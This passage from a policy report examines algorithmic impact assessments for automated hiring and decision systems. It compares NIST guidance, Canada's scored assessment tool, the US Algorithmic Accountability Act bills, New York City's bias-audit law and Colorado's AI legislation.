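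Monitoring also requires applicants' demographic data. An employer can ask applicants to provide it voluntarily, store it where recruiters cannot see it, and give the monitoring team only totals, but some applicants will decline to answer. Federal policy is moving away from collecting such data. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, in which employers, unions and public bodies report figures by race and sex. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the 2–1 vote only opened the proposal to public comment. The reports cover workers and union members rather than job applicants, so ending them would not prevent an employer from monitoring a screener, but it could remove a reason to maintain the categories.

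Recourse channels can catch mistakes that averages miss. Schwartz and colleagues cite consumer credit as a model for explanation and appeal. US law requires lenders to send a notice explaining a refusal. A rejected job applicant who learns that the screener misread a career break can have the error corrected, and the employer can fix it for others. Appeals are a poor way to discover group bias, though, because each applicant sees one rejection and nobody outside the company can calculate the ratio of 0.70. Some people never learn that software rejected them, so they have no reason to appeal. The employer should include the number of appeals and successful appeals by group in its monitoring.

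Schwartz and colleagues call it a misstep to assess a system only at the start, because its goals and results can change. NIST suggests repeating assessments at key stages and linking their frequency to how often the system changes. The screener should be reassessed whenever it is used for a new type of job, the vendor updates it, or its cut-off score is raised, and also after a run of successful appeals.

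### Canada's compulsory assessment

Canada has required much of its federal government to complete algorithmic impact assessments since 2019, under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Departments answer a questionnaire, which produces a score and an impact level. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists AI résumé screening among the covered uses. The directive applies even when an official makes the final decision, so calling a screener "decision support" does not exempt it. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems.

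The questionnaire, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in late 2024. The risk questions carry up to 169 points:

- Project, including the reasons for automating: 22
- System: 17
- Algorithm: 15
- Type of decision: 8
- Impact on people and the environment: 52
- Data: 55

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for other measures, such as data quality checks and an appeals process. A department that earns at least 80 percent of these points, or 62 points, may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, sets the level: I up to 25 percent, II up to 50, III up to 75 and IV above that.

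Suppose a department's résumé screener scores 96 risk points. That is 57 percent, or Level III. With 62 mitigation points the score falls to 81.6, or 48 percent, and the screener drops to Level II. The difference matters because each level brings its own duties. The main ones in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* were:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
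|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | Human decides | Human decides |
| Explanation | General, published | General, published | Also individual, with each refusal | Same as Level III |
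| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments also have to test for bias, monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. The government revised the directive in June 2025, and The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for older systems to comply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out proposals for that revision, including notice at every level, a senior official's approval at Levels I and II, and a record of complaints and staff overrides of the system.

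The human decision at Levels III and IV is harder to arrange when software carries out a series of steps by itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for AI agents, concludes that an institution using agents needs some way to apply the directive's conditions to the agents' work.

The Canadian tool adds points rather than multiplying impact by likelihood, but adding can also hide a severe harm. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and type of decision would score 60 points. If it scored nothing elsewhere, its total would be 36 percent, which is only Level II, and under the 2023 duties it could decide cases without a human. It would need 27 more points to reach Level III, though it would probably get some for using personal data. Data questions carry more weight than impact questions, so the level partly reflects how sensitive the information is rather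 than how badly a mistake would hurt someone.

Two other scoring rules reward the wrong behavior. A department can earn 67 of the 77 mitigation points, or 87 percent, without any points for consultation, and still get the full deduction. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so on risk questions a team that has not investigated a problem gets a lower score than one that has found it. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score would be safer and would encourage teams to investigate.

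No score on the questionnaire rules out building a system, although Level IV requires the Treasury Board's approval. To fill this gap, the 2024 review proposed a list of unacceptable uses, including AI that infers people's emotions to judge their skills.

The Canadian rules are stricter than SP 1270 on timing. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, publishes the second version, and reviews it on a schedule. A change in the population the system serves counts as a significant modification and requires a new assessment, but retraining a model does not if it leaves the system's analytical capabilities and functioning largely unchanged. That exception is risky for a résumé screener because new training data could lower one group's pass rate while the software does the same job as before. Only outcome monitoring, which the rules require separately,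 would reveal the drop.

### Who controls the assessment

Schwartz and colleagues warn that the people under assessment may have "undue influence" over how the organization designs or uses the assessment. In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat writes the questions and sets the points, so a department cannot leave out an awkward category of harm. The department still answers the questions itself, under the official responsible for the program that would use the system. It also chooses its own peer reviewers, according to a Government of Canada guide (2025). The 2024 review proposed that reviewers examine the completed questionnaire as well as the system, which would at least give someone outside the team a reason to check the answers.

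Companies have stronger incentives to write a favorable assessment. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Andrew Selbst (2021) argued that regulators must rely on firms' cooperation because only the firms have the necessary information. The profit motive and fear of liability influence what firms write, so Selbst expected that it would be difficult, in the short term, for assessments to get firms to reduce harm early. Selbst still favored assessments because regulators can learn from even incomplete records how companies build these systems, and because the practice may slowly change industry norms. This defense depends on regulators or the public seeing the records. Canada has required publication before launch since the *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2023), but an employer that follows SP 1270 can keep its assessment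 private.

Evidence on the Canadian system is more about its paperwork than its results. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) found that agencies including the federal police and the veterans' department had used the tool, and that its designers kept revising the scoring. Full compliance could not be assumed, since one aim of the 2024 review was to increase and verify it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analyzes how Canada's federal AI Register describes government systems, and *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines unequal accountability in the country's visa triage system. Research on a public register can show gaps in what the government discloses, but it cannot show whether an assessment changed anyone's visa decision.

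*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) came closer to testing whether assessments have an effect. Teams drawn from 38 university students each completed one of three existing assessments for an imaginary generative AI system. The study found early signs that the exercise changed how students saw the system's risks and the responsibility of AI experts, but students also doubted that the forms would help people foresee and prevent harm. The students also had no product to launch and no pressure from a manager to launch one. A stronger test would count the systems that departments changed or abandoned because of an assessment, or compare refusal rates by group before and after one. No such figures appear to be public for Canada, although departments have been completing the questionnaire for more than six years.

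## The Algorithmic Accountability Act bills and the record of legal mandates

Schwartz and colleagues cite H.R. 2231, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, in a footnote to their passage on impact assessments. The bill would have required large companies to carry out the kind of assessment that NIST can only recommend. Congress did not pass it, and its sponsors introduced new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

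The footnote shows that NIST knew of the bill. There is much less evidence that SP 1270 influenced the bills. The versions since 2022 name NIST, but Congress received the first in February 2022, almost six weeks before SP 1270 came out. The U.S. Senate's latest version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, consult NIST's director when it writes rules and guidance. Companies would follow relevant NIST standards when they test for privacy risks, and NIST could read their reports to help develop future standards. The bill mentions neither SP 1270 nor the AI RMF. The clause closest to SP 1270's subject, on comparing results by race, sex and other traits, does not refer to NIST.

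### From 2019 to 2025

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. According to *Algorithmic Accountability Act Reflects Growing Interest in Regulation of AI* (2019), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the bill called for separate studies of automated decision systems and data protection. For a "high-risk" system, a company would have had to describe the system, weigh its costs and benefits, assess the risks of privacy breaches and of biased or inaccurate decisions, and explain how it would reduce those risks. The company could have chosen whether to publish any of this.

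The sponsors largely rewrote the bill in 2022. The new text dropped the separate data protection study and focused on "critical decisions" about people's lives. It also added reports to the FTC, a public database and new FTC staff to handle them. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) kept this design, and the 2025 Senate bill, S. 2164, repeats the 2023 duties to assess, consult and report almost word for word. The number of senators sponsoring the bill fell from twelve in 2023 to eight in 2025.

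Clarke introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), H.R. 5511, on 19 September 2025, about three months after Wyden's Senate bill of 25 June. The two bills share most of their mechanisms but differ in which systems they cover. The Senate bill covers any software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". The House bill applies to a "covered algorithm", which Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, a summary of the bill, describes as a process using machine learning, natural language processing, AI or similar techniques. Software that rejects every job applicant with an employment gap of more than two years applies a fixed rule and involves no learning, so the Senate bill would cover it and the House bill might not. Such rules can discriminate as effectively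 as a trained model, so the Senate's wording is better.

### What the Senate bill would require

The Senate bill applies to companies with average annual receipts above $50 million or equity above $250 million, and to those that use identifying information on more than a million people, households or devices to build or run decision systems. Vendors that supply these companies are covered if they have more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. The bill covers only businesses under the FTC's general jurisdiction, which excludes banks, most nonprofits and government agencies. It could therefore apply to a mortgage broker's scoring model but not to a bank's.

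A critical decision is one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost of, education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, healthcare, housing or legal services. The FTC could add comparable areas by rule.

If the employer whose résumé screener favored group A over group B were large enough to be covered, it would have to describe, before launch, how recruiters previously chose applicants and what harm that method did. It would consult its own staff and outsiders, such as advocates for the affected groups, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why. It would also test the screener, document its training data, compare results across groups and combinations of groups, and examine whether applicants can appeal or opt out.

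The comparison would show the ratio of 0.70, and the employer would have to try to remove or reduce the harm. If it left the gap in place, it would have to document a compelling, non-discriminatory interest and explain why nothing else could serve it. These requirements go well beyond SP 1270, which would allow the employer to launch after simply noting the gap.

Nearly every duty in the bill applies only "to the extent possible", and the company compares groups only on characteristics "for which the covered entity has information". An employer that never asked applicants their race could therefore list the missing data as a reason for not completing the test. The bill mentions estimating group membership from proxies such as ZIP codes, and a strict FTC rule could narrow this gap by specifying when a company must use them.

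The employer would keep the full assessment for three years after it retired the screener, but the bill would not require it to share the assessment with anyone. The FTC would get a summary report before launch and another every year. These summaries would include the differences between groups, so the agency would see the 0.70.

The public database would show who uses a system, for what decision, which uses the company has publicly ruled out, where the data came from and how to appeal. It would list the types of metric the company used but not the results, so a rejected applicant could learn that the employer had measured selection rates but not what the rates were. The FTC's annual report would contain only aggregated statistics and anonymized lessons.

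The FTC would enforce the law as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices, with civil penalties that exceeded $50,000 per violation in 2025. State attorneys general and other authorized state officials could also sue, but the bill gives applicants no right to sue. It would add a technology bureau of at least 50 people to the FTC and allow 25 more enforcement staff.

| | SP 1270 | Senate bill, 2025 |
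|---|---|---|
| Duty | Recommends assessing impacts at a reasonable cadence | Requires assessment before and after launch, and an attempt to reduce serious harm |
| Trigger | The organization's own choice | Large company or its vendor; critical decision |
| Independence of the assessor | Warns against undue influence by those under assessment | Company assesses itself; consults outsiders where possible |
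| Publication | None required | Summary to the FTC; a small part of it to the public |
| Penalty | None | FTC penalties; suits by state officials |

If Congress passed the bill, the FTC would have two years to write its rules, which would take effect two years after that, giving companies years to prepare. But neither the Senate bill nor the House bill has come close to passing. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a bill-tracking record, showed no action on S. 2164 by early September 2026 beyond its referral to the Senate commerce committee, and the House bill had likewise gone no further than its own committee. Every sponsor in both chambers is a Democrat. Unless enacted, both bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

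### The arguments over a mandate

The simplest argument for a mandate is that organizations can ignore voluntary guidance. In its press release, the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) criticizes corporations that "offload the final decision" to biased systems in the most sensitive parts of people's lives. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America says in the same release that the bill would shift "the vast information imbalance" between individuals and the organizations that use these systems. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that has supported the bill since 2019, also bases its case mainly on transparency.

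The ACLU (2021), a US civil liberties organization, had made the argument about information to NIST in comments on the draft of SP 1270. It wanted companies to publish their audits and impact assessments, including the results, the reasoning, and the assessor's relationship to the company. It pointed to an audit of HireVue, a company that sells hiring software, in which the auditor did not independently analyze HireVue's data or directly evaluate its models. A reader who knew only that an audit had taken place would have been misled. The ACLU also told NIST that technical standards would not be enough without legislation and regulation.

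Its best example is Idaho's Medicaid program, which used an automated system to allocate benefits and cut them for many people. Federal law already entitled those people to an explanation, but the program's staff could not interpret their own system. Outsiders could examine it only after the ACLU of Idaho sued, and the analysis found that its workings had no scientific justification. The case supports a mandatory record, though not necessarily this bill, which would not have covered a state agency.

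Businesses object most to costs and vague duties. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to Colorado's draft rules on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw argued that some of the rules were "operationally infeasible", that the state had published no estimate of what they would cost, and that it had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

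Parts of this complaint would apply to the federal bill, which requires companies to consult "as frequently as necessary" and leaves the FTC to define that. But the bill gives companies twice the delay that Crenshaw requested. It also tells the FTC to consider the administrative burden when it writes the rules, though this does not replace a cost estimate.

In 2019 the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, also objected that the first bill singled out automated decisions when human ones can be just as harmful. The later versions partly address this by requiring companies to evaluate the process that a new system replaces. If recruiters had passed group B at an even lower rate than the screener does, the company should report that in its assessment.

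The drafters evidently expected objections about trade secrets as well, so they let companies keep the full assessment private and told the FTC to minimize commercial risk when it designs the database. From the ACLU's point of view, that concession is the bill's main weakness, because the ACLU wanted results made public. It would also ideally leave assessments to third parties with no stake in whether anyone uses the system. Under the bill, independent auditing is one of several ways a company may consult people.

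The Trump administration rejects disparate-impact liability, a premise behind much of this legislation. In an April 2025 order, President Trump argued that such liability virtually requires businesses to consider race to avoid being sued. In a December 2025 order, he objected that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

Measuring a gap does not require anyone to adjust scores by race, but a duty to reduce the gap could tempt a company to do so. The Senate bill says a company may leave a harm in place if the remedy "would violate civil rights or other laws". A company could also address the gap without using race, for example by dropping a penalty for breaks in employment that does not predict performance. The administration's objection is therefore stronger against a legal limit on unequal results than against a duty to measure them and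 explain what was done.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, a narrower mandate that the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, and compares each group's rate with the highest group's. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

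This law is stricter than the federal bill in requiring an independent auditor and public figures. But it sets no passing mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the screener, although the employer could still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

The law also applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool meets this definition if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside several other factors may decide that the law does not apply to it, and it does not have to disclose that decision.

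The best field evidence on the law is *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues. In the study, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Employers make that judgment privately, so an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

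Nearly all of the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most hiring tools treat groups fairly, or equally that employers with bad results stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not cover them, leaving mostly good results in public view. If some employers dropped biased tools, that would be a partial success, since it changed how they treat applicants. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it did not measure whether anyone's chances of being hired improved.

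A regulator with access to employers' records could settle some of this, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. It received only two about these tools in roughly two years, according to a December 2025 audit of its enforcement by the New York State Comptroller. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

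So few employers had posted notices a candidate could find that the small number of complaints is unsurprising. New York also provides little evidence about businesses' objection to the cost, because few employers visibly complied.

The federal bill would avoid one of the city's mistakes. It covers any system whose result serves as a basis for a decision, so a company could not exempt its screening software by having a recruiter make the final choice. The new FTC staff could also do some enforcement without waiting for complaints. But each company would still decide for itself whether it was covered, so its absence from the public database would be as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York. The bill could fix this by requiring large companies that use software to rank or reject people, but consider themselves exempt, to file a short statement explaining why.

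### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado came closer than any other state to making the full assessment compulsory for private companies. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, required companies using high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. The act also gave legal weight to NIST's voluntary framework, the AI RMF. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise complied with the framework or a comparable standard. This defense came close to writing managerialization into law, and it would have been a useful test of whether the procedures deserved legal weight.

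The test never took place because legislators postponed the act and then abandoned it. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates its repeal and replacement by SB 26-189 to 14 May 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) describes the new law as narrower than the original, which the state never implemented. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's amended AI law appears to have dropped the compulsory impact assessment. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a bank will have to disclose that it uses AI in decisions about customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. Crenshaw also mentions a duty of meaningful human review. None of these duties requires a company to study a system's effects on different groups before launch.

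PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is true of individual outcomes, since someone refused a loan because of a wrong address will be better off under the new law than under one that produced only an internal document. But correcting errors in a person's file doesn't help when a model refuses one group far more often on accurate data.

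The law's effect will depend partly on rules the state attorney general had not finished by late October. The Chamber wants a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision, the same kind of boundary that let New York employers exempt themselves. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules at the same stage. Enforcement is also in some doubt. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that it was suspended after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier act in April 2026, but the state has kept preparing rules for a January start.

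Federal law has not removed these state and city mandates. The December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act would leave stricter state and local laws in force. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a rival bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic and Republican Lawmakers Introduce Two Opposing AI Bills* describes as a national framework to limit regulatory barriers. On 20 November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's law and California's regulations on automated decisions to apply from 1 January 2027.
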